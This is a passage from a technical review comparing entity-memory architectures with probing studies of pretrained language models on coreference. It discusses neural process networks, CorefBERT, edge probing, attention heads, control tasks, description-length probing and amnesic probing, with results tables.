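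*Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks* (Bosselut, Levy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a model for recipes. The model starts with one vector for each item on the ingredient list. For each sentence, it selects an action, such as washing or cutting, and the ingredients affected, then computes a new vector from the action and those ingredients. When a recipe says to mix flour and water, the same new vector should overwrite the vectors for both, since they no longer exist separately. The model uses the new vector to predict changes in location, temperature, shape, cleanliness, composition and whether the food is cooked.

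In the main test, the model had to pick out the ingredients that each step affects, including those the sentence leaves out, as in "Let cool". It reached an F1 of 55.39, compared with 48.57 for a recurrent entity network that Bosselut and colleagues adapted to recipes. Almost all of that advantage depends on the component that lets the model carry over its selection from the previous sentence, without which the score falls to 48.91. A two-layer recurrent network that only recognised ingredients also beat the adapted entity network, scoring 50.98. The full model found only about a fifth of the ingredients that had already gone into a mixture.

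The main differences between the four designs are as follows.

| Model | What it stores | When the store changes | What it needs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityNLM | A blend of old and new information for each entity | At each word of a mention, for that entity only | Coreference labels |
| Reference-aware model | The hidden state at each entity's latest mention | At each mention, by overwriting | Coreference labels |
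| Recurrent entity network | A fixed number of slots with keys and contents | After each input, for every slot whose gate opens | Questions and answers |
| Neural process network | A vector for each listed ingredient | After each sentence, for the ingredients the action affects | Ingredient lists, and rough labels for actions and their effects |

### Better linking without knowledge of the entities

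All of these results measure performance, so they don't show that the vectors contain what the designers intended. *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?* (Aina, Silberer and colleagues, 2019) tested this directly, and its findings are the strongest evidence against assuming that they do.

One study compared a plain recurrent network with two entity-centric versions of about the same size, using dialogue from the first two seasons of the television series *Friends*. The models received the words and each speaker's name, and had to link mentions such as "I", "she" or "the woman" to the right character. One entity-centric version added a fixed vector for each character. The other, adapted from the recurrent entity network, also gave each character a second vector that could change during a scene.

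Both entity-centric models had a higher F1 than the plain network when F1 was computed for each character and averaged over all 78 classes. The plain network scored 34.4, the version with fixed vectors 49.6 and the version with changing vectors 52.5. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. All three models did about equally well on the main characters, so the gain came from characters with few examples in the training data.

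To find the cause, the researchers switched off updates to the changing memory during testing, and the score did not drop. The model had learned not to use this memory, which was meant to track each character through a scene.

Much of the improvement came from the entity-centric models using the same vector for a character as speaker and as the person referred to. This makes it easy to learn that "I" refers to the speaker, even if the model has learned nothing else about that person. The plain network has to learn the link separately for every character. This difference matters a great deal because first-person mentions make up 44% of the data. Another part of the gain came from an extra layer between the hidden state and the answer, and an ordinary layer in its place worked almost as well.

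Aina and colleagues also tested what the character vectors contained. They wrote 231 descriptions that each fit exactly one character, such as "This person is the brother of Monica Geller", and asked the models which character each one described. The fixed-vector model was right 2.2% of the time and the changing-vector model 1.3%, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. On a simpler test of the characters' gender, which a model needs to know to resolve "he" and "she", the two models scored 55 and 61, against 50 for a random baseline.

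These models were small, trained on little dialogue, and not pretrained as language models. Aina and colleagues suggest pretraining as a possible remedy and still find the idea behind entity-centric models plausible. The changing memory may also have been redundant, because a recurrent network already has a memory. On bAbI, where the network that encoded each sentence was much simpler, updating the memory was necessary. Still, the study shows that a slot labeled with a character's name need not contain any information about that character, and that a better score on a reference task is not evidence that it does.

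### Entity memories in transformers

The models described so far are all recurrent networks. *E.T.* (Stylianou and Vlahavas, 2020) adds stored entity vectors to GPT-2, which is a transformer. Its Entity-Transformer has an extra attention step in each layer that lets a word's vector draw on a stored vector for the entity the word refers to. As in the model by Yang and colleagues, the stored vector comes from the entity's latest mention. Stylianou and Vlahavas trained the small version of GPT-2 on the CoNLL-2012 data with and without this addition.

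The results are mixed and hard to interpret. On the CoNLL-2012 validation texts the two models were practically equal, with perplexities of 1.20 with the entity memory and 1.19 without. Something in the measurement is probably wrong, because both figures are far below the perplexities of 5.52 and 4.80 on the training data and would mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of over 80%.

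On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, perplexity was 196.81 with the addition and 219.97 without it. However, the researchers had no coreference labels for LAMBADA and marked every word as belonging to no entity. The model therefore had no entity vectors to use, and any benefit must come from training with the labels. The same applies to part of the evidence on names, in which a recogniser that used the new model's word vectors reached an F1 of 57, compared with 54 for plain GPT-2.

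In *Towards Coherent and Consistent Use of Entities in Narrative Generation*, Papalampidi, Cao and Kočiský (2022) added an entity memory to a pretrained transformer of about 300 million parameters and had it write stories from a list of entities. Language models of the time tended to drop their protagonists after a while and bring in irrelevant new characters. The memory has a slot for each listed entity, with a fixed key and a changing value, and every layer can use it. After each chunk of text, the model updates the slots that the chunk used most.

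When the model had access to the whole story, the memory made almost no difference to word prediction. On plot summaries from Wikipedia, perplexity was 15.97 with the memory and 16.06 without it. The memory helped when the researchers cut the earlier text available to the model to 100 tokens or fewer, as would happen partway through a book. This makes sense because a separate record is most useful for things the model can no longer look up in the text. Models in 2026 can process far more text at once, so they lose access to earlier text much later in a story.

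The effect on the stories themselves was larger. Papalampidi and colleagues divided each story into ten sections and measured the distance between the first and last section that mentioned a protagonist. On the plot summaries, this distance averaged 3.29 sections for the plain model, 5.16 with the memory and 5.65 in stories by people. Human judges also rated the stories written with the memory as more coherent, 2.54 compared with 2.36 on a three-point scale. On a second set of stories, mostly everyday ones with fewer names, the memory raised the average distance only from 5.22 sections to 5.45.

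A model whose entity memory never changed did just as well as the one that updated it. Using only the fixed keys, it produced stories whose protagonists spanned 5.18 sections, and judges picked these stories as the best of three slightly more often than those from the model with updates. Judges saw no significant difference between the models in character consistency, where an up-to-date record of each character ought to help most. The model with updates scored slightly higher on the automatic measure of consistency, but that measure hardly correlated with the judges' ratings. As in the *Friends* study, the gain seems to come from having a stable slot for each entity rather than from tracking what happens to it.

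The model also needed supervision to organise its memory around entities. During training, the researchers labelled the text with an automatic coreference system and penalised the model when a word used the wrong memory slot. Without this penalty, perplexity on the plot summaries rose to 17.76, worse than with no memory.

### Changing the training objective instead

A model might benefit more from training on coreference than from an entity memory. *Coreferential Reasoning Learning for Language Representation* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces CorefBERT, which has no such memory. It is BERT trained further on Wikipedia with one new task. The task hides one occurrence of a noun that appears several times in a passage, and the model must recover it by pointing to another occurrence. If "Claire" appears twice and the second is hidden, the model should point to the first. The task needs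 no coreference labels because it assumes that repeated nouns refer to the same thing, which is often but not always true.

The probability of pointing from the hidden token *i* to token *j* is proportional to

exp((*V* ⊙ *h*ⱼ)ᵀ*h*ᵢ),

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the contextual vectors and *V* is a learned vector of weights. The linear coreference probe of Liu and colleagues could compute the same weighted product. The exercise therefore trains the model to put information about repeated mentions in a form that a very simple classifier can use.

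Ye and colleagues tested CorefBERT on QUOREF, a set of reading questions of which 78% require coreference. After training on the questions, the base version of BERT had an F1 of 68.56 and CorefBERT 72.96. But CorefBERT also dropped one of BERT's original training tasks, predicting whether one passage follows another. On the development questions, dropping that task raised F1 from 67.3 to 70.6, and adding the coreference training raised it to 72.3. About two thirds of the improvement on those questions therefore came from dropping the task, and a third from the coreference training.

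The gain was also smaller for stronger models. It was 4.4 points for BERT-base, 2.9 for BERT-large and 0.7 for the large version of RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but much more pretraining and never used the unhelpful exercise. The new exercise also covers only nouns, so it doesn't train the model to connect "He" with "Tom Brandt". On GAP, the dataset of ambiguous pronouns, RoBERTa scored 77.8 with and without the new exercise.

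## The view that ordinary pretraining already supplies the information

RoBERTa gained nothing on GAP from the exercise with repeated nouns, possibly because its ordinary pretraining had already taught it whatever the exercise could add. The best early evidence for this view comes from a study by Tenney and colleagues, which the other side also cites. The BERT scores they added later don't fit well with the study's conclusion that contextual vectors encode grammar better than meaning.

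### How edge probing works

Tenney and colleagues' method, edge probing, treats every annotation as a label on one stretch of text, called a span, or on a pair of spans. The probe receives two marked mentions for coreference and one marked name for entity type, so it never has to find the spans itself.

Take the spans "Anna Keller" and "her" from the first bicycle sentence. The probe first mixes the frozen model's layers into a single vector per token:

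*e* = γ(*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*_L*h*_L)

Here *h*₀ is the context-free input vector and *h*₁ to *h*_L are the contextual vectors. The weights *s* are positive and add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. The probe learns *s* and γ separately for each task, so it can give more weight to whichever layers are most useful.

Next, the probe shrinks each token's vector to 256 numbers and combines the vectors in each span into one by taking a weighted average. It computes a score for each token and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If "Anna" scores 0 and "Keller" scores 1, the weights are 27% and 73%. Finally, the probe joins the two span vectors end to end and feeds them into a two-layer network, which outputs the probability of each label.

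The probe receives only vectors pooled from within each span, not those for "sold" or "bicycle", so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "Anna", "Keller" and "her". Both spans come from the same sentence, so this test would not pair "Tom Brandt" with "He".

### Scores with and without context

The table compares the full probes of ELMo and BERT-large with each model's lexical baseline. All scores are F1, with a margin of error of half a point or less.

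| Task | ELMo: baseline | ELMo: full | BERT-large: baseline | BERT-large: full | ELMo's errors that BERT-large removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 90.4 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 96.9 | 6% |
| Types of phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 | 69.0 | 87.0 | 16% |
| Grammatical links | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 | 25% |
| Entity types | 92.0 | 95.6 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 20% |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 | 46% |

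With context, GPT's coreference score rises from 71.8 to 86.3 and BERT-base's from 74.9 to 90.2. Context removes 35% of the baseline's coreference errors for ELMo, 51% for GPT and 65% for BERT-large. For BERT-large, it also removes 58% of the errors on types of phrase and 77% on grammatical links, so by this measure the model gains about as much from context on coreference as on grammar. In the linear probes of Liu and colleagues, BERT-large removed only 30% of the coreference errors.

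The gains on entity types look small because the baseline is high, since a name like "Tom Brandt" nearly always refers to a person, whatever the sentence. ELMo still removes about 44% of the baseline's errors, and BERT-large about 57%. Both BERT models in this test ran on lowercased text, and Tenney and colleagues found no difference when they tried versions with capitals. Capitals therefore seem to matter much less for classifying a name than for finding it, a task on which Liu and colleagues found that the lowercased GPT did badly.

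Early models score close to chance on a second coreference test, which uses pronouns that grammar can't resolve, as in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". Half of the pairs are true, so random guessing scores about 50. ELMo scores 53.5, slightly below its own baseline of 54.3, and BERT-base scores 54.9. BERT-large averages 61.4 over five runs, with a margin of error of about six points. Some of those runs scored in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s, and the test set has only 379 pairs. The result is at most a hint that the largest model had begun to use knowledge of what characters and audiences want.

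### How much comes from distant words

A good score could come from the neighbouring words, or even from the network's design rather than anything it learned. Tenney and colleagues tested both possibilities on ELMo.

Tenney and colleagues extended the lexical baseline so that the probe could also use the context-free vectors of one or two words on each side of every word in a span. Averaged over all the tasks, adding one word on each side closed 72% of the gap between the baseline and full ELMo, and adding two closed 79%. With two words on each side, the baseline matched ELMo at labelling phrase types but lagged behind it on coreference and other tasks that depend on meaning. They infer that ELMo's gains on those tasks come largely from more distant words.

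For the second, they kept ELMo's input layer and replaced all the weights above it with random ones. This network still passes information between words, but it hasn't learned how to do so. It clearly beat the lexical baseline, but on average the learned weights accounted for over 70% of full ELMo's improvement.

Together the two tests make it likely that ELMo learned in pretraining to carry useful information over a distance. They don't quite prove this for coreference, because full ELMo can draw on more distant words than the window probe and has also had far more training. Testing a pretrained network limited to two words on each side would have separated these two differences. The evidence is more direct for grammatical links. As the distance between the linked words grew from zero to eight tokens, ELMo's score fell by only 7 points, while the scores of the window and random-weight versions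 fell quickly. All of these tests stay within one sentence, so the distances are modest.

### The conclusion and the BERT results

Tenney and colleagues conclude that contextual vectors "encode syntax more so than higher-level semantics". This was a fair summary of the first version of their paper, which appeared before BERT and covered ELMo, GPT and CoVe, an older network trained on translation. None of the three scored above 84.0 on coreference. The revised paper added the two BERT models and raised GPT's coreference score from 83.6 to 86.3 by using a learned mix of all its layers instead of joining the top layer to the input vectors.

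The conclusion stayed the same, but the coreference results no longer fit it. BERT-large improves on ELMo by 7.4 points on coreference, nearly as much as ELMo improves on its own baseline, while scores on the three grammatical tasks in the table change by 2.5 points or less. The grammatical tasks had less room for improvement, but BERT-large also removes a far larger share of ELMo's remaining errors on coreference than on the grammatical ones. According to the paper, deeper models may bring further improvement on difficult semantic tasks.

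Performance on semantic tasks in general did not improve this much. On judgements such as whether a participant in an event was aware of it, BERT-large is only about one point better than ELMo. The broader claim about syntax and semantics therefore still partly holds, with coreference as the exception. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement, because BERT has a different architecture, more layers and different training text.

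Researchers still use these tasks to test whether a model needs explicit structure. In *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fed a frozen model's vectors into a network that passes information along a sentence's grammatical links, and tested it on eight edge probing tasks, including coreference. Passing information along the links did little by itself and often lowered the scores, while an ordinary extra layer that ignored the links raised them. The added structure was grammatical, so the result bears only indirectly on entity memories, but it is a reason not to assume that a model lacks a structure just because its designers did not build it in.

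### An attention head that finds antecedents

A probe learns from labelled pairs, so some of its success may be due to that training. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, avoided this problem by using parts of BERT as classifiers without further training.

BERT-base has 144 attention heads, twelve in each layer. When the network computes a new vector for a word, each head assigns a weight to every word in the text, and words with larger weights contribute more. Clark and colleagues treated the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction. On the CoNLL-2012 data, they counted how often a head processing the main word of a mention gave the largest weight to the main word of one of the mention's antecedents. The fourth head of layer 5 did this 65% of the time.

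| Method (accuracy in %) | All mentions | Pronouns | Names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other mention | 27 | 29 | 29 | 19 |
| Nearest mention with the same main word | 52 | 47 | 67 | 40 |
| Hand-written rules | 69 | 70 | 77 | 60 |
| BERT's attention head | 65 | 64 | 73 | 58 |

The rule-based system first selects an identical mention, then one with the same main word, then one that agrees in number, gender and person. A trained coreference system scored 83%, though it worked on complete documents and had to find the mentions itself. The attention head comes within four points of the rule-based system, although BERT was given neither the rules nor any coreference labels. Its biggest advantages over matching main words are on descriptions and pronouns, which often refer to the same entity in different words. Clark and colleagues suggest that the head can match synonyms.

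There are reasons for caution. The researchers needed labels to pick the best of the 144 heads, and they cut each document to 128 tokens, so no antecedent was far away. The rules also get 70% of pronouns right with little more than word matching and agreement, so the head could reach 64% without anything deeper.

A large attention weight also doesn't prove that a head affects what the model predicts. Recent work tests this by intervening on the heads. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) identifies two heads in layer 23 of a language model that attend to the antecedent of a singular pronoun, and names them "Pronoun Selection" heads. Replacing their output changes which pronoun the model predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) studies whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has introduced for a person. In most of the models tested, switching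 off a small set of heads greatly reduced accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced accuracy no more than switching off random heads did, perhaps because the computation in that model is spread over many heads.

### Where coreference appears in the layers

If coreference scores came only from matching words, the input layer would be enough. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, used edge probing to find out where in BERT the information becomes available. They trained a series of probes, the first with access only to the input layer and each later one with access to one more layer. The gain in F1 from adding layer *ℓ* is Δ_ℓ, and the gains give an average called the expected layer:

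expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + *L* × Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

Suppose a three-layer network scores 70 at the input and then 74, 82 and 84. The gains are 4, 8 and 2, and the expected layer is 26/14, or about 1.9.

Across BERT-large's layers, parts of speech came first, then phrase types, grammatical links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and finally coreference. The learned weights for mixing the layers gave the same order. The first few layers were enough for many examples, but the mixing weights were largest in layers 9 to 20, which suggests that the most useful vectors form much later. ELMo's mixing weights for coreference showed only a weak preference for any layer, consistent with its lower score.

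In the sentence "he would not stop to help him either", for example, "he" and "him" must be different people. In layers 5 to 7, the probes on BERT-base settled on "to help him" as the purpose of stopping, and at layer 8 they ruled out coreference between the two pronouns. The model seems to have used the semantic role to tell the pronouns apart, although the order alone doesn't show that it did.

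Later studies dispute that tasks follow a clean order across layers. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) reproduced the original results on BERT-base but found that the expected layer also depends on how far apart the relevant words are. Coreference moved to higher layers when pairs with more text between them were included, and varying the mix of distances could produce 196 different rankings of the same seven tasks. Coreference may therefore appear late partly because its mentions tend to be far apart, rather than because it is an especially advanced kind of analysis. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) also found no conclusive support for a clean separation by layer. The case for pretraining doesn't depend on the exact order, though, only on later layers adding information about coreference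 that the input lacks. Both the F1 scores and the work on distance suggest that they do.

### Training BERT to resolve coreference

The researchers behind *BERT for Coreference Resolution* took an existing coreference system that used ELMo, put BERT in ELMo's place, and trained the whole network on OntoNotes. For two spans *x* and *y*, the system computes

*s*(*x*, *y*) = *s*_m(*x*) + *s*_m(*y*) + *s*_c(*x*, *y*),

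where *s*_m measures how likely a span is to be a mention and *s*_c how well the two match. It then chooses the most probable antecedent.

The ELMo version had an average F1 of 73.0 on OntoNotes, BERT-base 73.9 and BERT-large 76.9. On GAP, without any training on that dataset, the scores were 73.5, 82.8 and 85.0. Labels and system design were nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from the pretrained network, including its size. Kantor and Globerson's system kept BERT frozen and still reached 76.6 on OntoNotes. This is strong evidence that the information was there before any coreference training, though the system also built explicit entity-level representations on top of BERT, which may explain part of the score.

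*SpanBERT* (Joshi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) improved pretraining by hiding whole stretches of text instead of scattered tokens and training the network to predict each stretch from the vectors at its edges. This raised the OntoNotes score further, to 79.6, without coreference labels in pretraining or an entity memory. *Coreference Resolution as Query-based Span Prediction* (2019) reached 83.1 with the large version of SpanBERT, but it also redesigned the part that links mentions, so pretraining explains only some of that increase.

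BERT-large still did worse on long documents. Its F1 on the development texts was 84.5 for documents of up to 128 tokens and 72.8 for those of more than 1,152. It did best with segments of 384 word pieces and worse with 512, the longest it could process. The researchers suggest that BERT used long passages poorly because most of its pretraining was on short ones.

Kahardipraja and colleagues found the same weakness when they probed the span vectors of these trained models. With BERT-large, the probe had an overall F1 of 93.7. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 68% when they replaced one mention in each pair with a random one but kept the original labels, so it was not simply memorising answers. But F1 dropped by about 7 points as the distance between mentions grew to 250 tokens, and at 451 to 475 tokens it was down to 75 for BERT-large and 67 for BERT-base. Some groups of distant pairs had as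 few as 50 examples, so the lowest figures are uncertain. The models had been trained on documents split into separate segments of 384 word pieces for BERT-large and 128 for BERT-base. If the probe's vectors came from segments of these lengths, two mentions 450 tokens apart were never in BERT's input together, so neither vector could contain anything about the other mention.

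## Why probes of the same model give different answers

In 2019, two research groups each froze BERT-large and trained a probe on coreference labels from OntoNotes. Liu and colleagues reported an accuracy of 81%, which they used as part of their case for adding entity representations. Tenney and colleagues reported an F1 of 91.4, which suggests that adding entity representations to BERT is much less necessary. Almost everything about the two experiments differed except the corpus and the model's name.

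| | Liu and colleagues | Tenney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version of BERT-large | With capitals | Lowercased |
| Input to the probe | The vectors of two single words, and their product | One pooled vector for each of two whole mentions |
| Layers | One at a time | A learned mixture of all |
| Probe | Linear | Two-layer network, after learned pooling |
| False pairs | One random pair for each true pair | All pairs of mentions without a link |
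| Measure | Accuracy | F1 |
| Pairs across sentences | Not stated | Apparently none |

Neither paper addresses the last row directly. Tenney and colleagues define their tasks on spans within a sentence, and their appendix treats each sentence as one example, with 248,000 training pairs from 116,000 sentences. That seems to rule out pairs across sentences. Liu and colleagues require only that the two words of a true pair belong to the same chain, and their appendix on task setup doesn't mention coreference. If their pairs range over whole documents, their probe had to link words much further apart, possibly including words that BERT never processed together.

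### Putting the scores on one scale

The scores of 81 and 91.4 can't be compared directly because the tests used different false pairs and different measures. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the test of Tenney and colleagues on ELMo with small changes, but reported accuracy instead of F1. ELMo's context-free vectors scored 89.9% accuracy, compared with an F1 of 75.3 in the original study.

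The two numbers are consistent if about one pair in five is true. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs are true, and that a probe misses 5 of them and wrongly links 5 others. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 75.

On the same assumption, an F1 of 91.4 means that the BERT-large probe finds about 18.3 of the 20 true pairs and wrongly links about 1.7 of the 80 false ones. At those error rates, its accuracy on equal numbers of true and false pairs would be about 95%, so the gap between the two studies is probably wider than it looks. This estimate is rough because false pairs from a single sentence may be easier or harder to reject than random ones.

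Comparing the lexical baselines is misleading in the same way. GloVe's accuracy of 73% is close to the F1 of 75.7 for BERT-large's input vectors, but always answering yes gives an accuracy of 50% in the first study and, if a fifth of the pairs are true, an F1 of only 33 in the second.

The choice of layers explains little of the gap. Liu and colleagues gained almost nothing by mixing layers, and Tenney and colleagues still reached 89.6 when, instead of mixing, they joined BERT-large's top layer to its input vectors. The probe and the input it receives seem to matter much more, since Kahardipraja and colleagues reached 91% accuracy with a stronger probe.

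A probe's results also depend on how it combines the words of a mention. In *A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations*, Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues (2020) compared six methods on eight frozen models, otherwise following Tenney and colleagues. They found that the choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. For coreference, the best methods used every word in the mention, and methods that used only the first and last words did worse. In "the man in the red coat", for example, the first and last words leave out "man", the most informative word. The differences shrank when the researchers also fine-tuned the models.

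Liu and colleagues gave their probe much less information. When BERT split a word into pieces, they used only the vector of the last piece, so for an unusual surname the probe might receive only the vector for the final few letters.

### What word form settles

GloVe's 73% shows that a probe can classify many pairs correctly without any context. Here is an invented example:

> Maria told Paul that David had lost her keys. Paul was angry, but Maria forgave him.

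"Him" is David. The false pairs in the table follow the procedure of Liu and colleagues.

| Later word | Earlier word in the true pair | Earlier word in the false pair | Does word form separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| her | Maria | Paul | Yes, by gender |
| Maria | Maria | David | Yes, the same name |
| Maria | her | Paul | Yes, by gender and name |
| Paul | Paul | her | Yes, the same name |
| him | David | Paul | No |

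A probe with access only to the words can get the first four rows entirely right. In the last row, the words give no basis for choosing David over Paul. If the probe answers yes to both pairs, it gets one right, for a total of nine out of ten.

Real texts have many more rows like the last one. Suppose word form fully determines the answer for some rows and the probe guesses on the rest. If *h* is the share of rows it guesses on, its accuracy is 1 − *h*/2. An accuracy of 73% then means *h* is 54%, so word form determines the answer for a little under half of the rows. For the linear probe on BERT-large, *h* is 38%. These figures are only a guide because real probes also make mistakes on easy pairs.

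### Control tasks

A larger probe might score well because it has memorised facts about words from its training labels, whatever the model's vectors contribute. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same everywhere. "Bicycle" might always be a verb, for example. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang then subtracted the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity:

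selectivity = real accuracy − control accuracy.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on a control task that assigns each word a random label. For a linear probe on ELMo's first contextual layer, selectivity is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0. For a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, it is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
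|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds only a tenth of a point on the real task but makes the probe far better at memorising. Shrinking the layer to ten units restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss on the real task. Probes are usually restrained with dropout, which randomly switches off some of their inputs during training, but it did not reliably help.

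Selectivity can also change how researchers rank layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second contextual layer scored 96.6%, barely above the 96.3% for an untrained network on top of the same input vectors. By accuracy alone, training seems to have added almost nothing to that layer. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words.

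Hewitt and Liang tested parts of speech and grammatical links, not coreference. Tenney and colleagues used the kind of probe that Hewitt and Liang distrust, with a hidden layer of a few hundred units, but they also trained it on context-free vectors, where memorising words should help just as much. Memorisation alone therefore can't easily explain the rise from 75.7 with context-free vectors to 91.4 with contextual ones.

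Subtracting the control score has its own problem, because part of that score may come from the vectors themselves. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained labels by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested the opposite. The paper questioned the assumption that a vector cannot encode random labels. The labels are random, but each depends on which word it is, and the vectors encode that.

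Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, presents them as a check on probe accuracy. A version in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could be useful for coreference. In that study, probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning recover an answer when the researchers transplant them. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by learning only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones. For coreference, the control would shuffle labels among pairs made up of the same words, such as all the pairs of "Paul" and "him", so that only context could make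 the score with real labels higher.

### Description length

Voita and Titov measured how hard it is for a probe to reach its score. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, using a probe's predictions. If the probe gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label costs

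−log₂ *p* bits.

Sending a correct label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe assigns to that label. That is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5 and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. The receiver also needs the probe, so the total, called the description length, includes the bits used to convey it.

Voita and Titov calculated this total in two ways. In the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train identical probes on those labels, use them to encode the next block, and retrain on everything sent so far. The blocks keep growing until all the labels have been sent. The total is small if a probe learns from few examples. In the variational code, the sender transmits the probe's weights explicitly, so a simple probe makes the total smaller.

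They first applied description length to Hewitt and Liang's random part-of-speech labels. With ELMo's context-free vectors, a large probe was 96.3% accurate on the random labels and 93.7% accurate on the real ones. But the variational code took 267,000 bits for the random labels and 163,000 for the real ones. The shorter code correctly indicates that the real labels are easier to learn.

The next table shows the online code length, in thousands of bits, for three of Tenney and colleagues' tasks. The last column is for a version of ELMo with random weights above the input layer.

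| Task | Context-free vectors | ELMo's first contextual layer | The same layer with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Entity types | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Coreference | 60 | 51 | 65 |

Context shortens the code by 58% for grammatical links, about a third for entity types and 15% for coreference. For ELMo, this measure supports Liu and colleagues' finding that context helped much less with coreference than with grammar.

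The online and variational codes don't fully agree on coreference. For ELMo's second layer, the online code is shorter with trained weights than with random ones, at 55,000 bits compared with 65,000. The variational code is slightly longer with trained weights, at 56,800 bits compared with 54,300. Voita and Titov consider agreement between the codes a sign that the method is reliable, so the coreference results deserve some caution. They also tested only ELMo, so their results don't cover BERT-large, whose coreference scores were much better. The method remains in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

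### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the usual preference for small probes. A model computes its vectors from a text, so they can't contain more information about the labels than the text does. With *I* for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another,

*I*(labels; vectors) ≤ *I*(labels; text).

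If a careful reader can work out from the text who "He" is, the text already contains that information. BERT can preserve or lose it but can't add to it. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers measuring how much information the vectors hold should use the best probe they can find, because a weaker one underestimates the amount. Hewitt and Liang accept that if the vectors lose nothing, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

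The usual reply is that what matters is how easily a probe can extract the information. An encrypted letter contains everything in the original but is little use without the key. Voita and Titov similarly argue for taking the probe's complexity into account, because a good representation should let a simple probe predict the labels.

The objection is weaker than it first appears for coreference probes, which receive only the vectors of two mentions. A gain over the lexical baseline therefore shows that those vectors contain information from the rest of the text. It doesn't show that the model resolved "He", because the vector might only contain information about nearby words, from which the probe infers the answer. Even ELMo with random weights raised coreference accuracy from 89.9% to 90.7%.

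### Absent, hard to extract or unused

Saying that a model captures little about coreference could mean that the information is absent from its vectors, that it is there but hard to extract, or that it is there but the model doesn't use it. Each of these claims needs a different kind of evidence.

A low score from a linear probe can't show that a model lacks coreference information. Stronger probes would also have to fail when given whole mentions and vectors computed from enough of the text. Such probes succeed on BERT-large, so the model is unlikely to lack this information entirely, at least for mentions that are close together.

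Researchers can test whether information is hard to extract by comparing small and large probes trained on the same vectors, or by measuring description length. The 2019 conclusion is most defensible as a claim that the information is hard to extract, since Liu and colleagues were interested in what a simple model can use. The evidence for this claim is still incomplete, because the stronger coreference probe received whole mentions as well as having a hidden layer.

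To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues removed a property from BERT's vectors and checked whether its word predictions changed. They first train a linear probe for the property, which gives a direction *w* in the space of vectors. With *w* scaled to length 1, they replace each vector *v* by

*v*′ = *v* − (*w* · *v*)*w*.

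If *w* is (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). They then train a new probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe can predict the property. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. If removing the property harms BERT's predictions more than the control does, those predictions probably depended on the property or on something closely tied to it. Elazar and colleagues found that a high probe score was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on a property.

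The method is hard to apply to coreference because coreference is a relation between two mentions, not a label on one vector. Removing the information a probe uses to link "Tom Brandt" and "He" might also remove gender and number, and that loss could itself make the model's predictions worse. The method also leaves behind information that only a non-linear probe can extract, and the model might still use it.

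### What the coreference labels measure

Better probes would still depend on the labels in the test data. Porada (2025) argues in a doctoral thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, that it is hard to infer a system's wider abilities from its scores on OntoNotes and similar benchmarks. One reason is that datasets define coreference differently. Statements about people or things in general are a difficult case. If a writer says "Cyclists avoid this road" and later "Cyclists want a new lane", it is debatable whether the two mentions of cyclists refer to the same entity.

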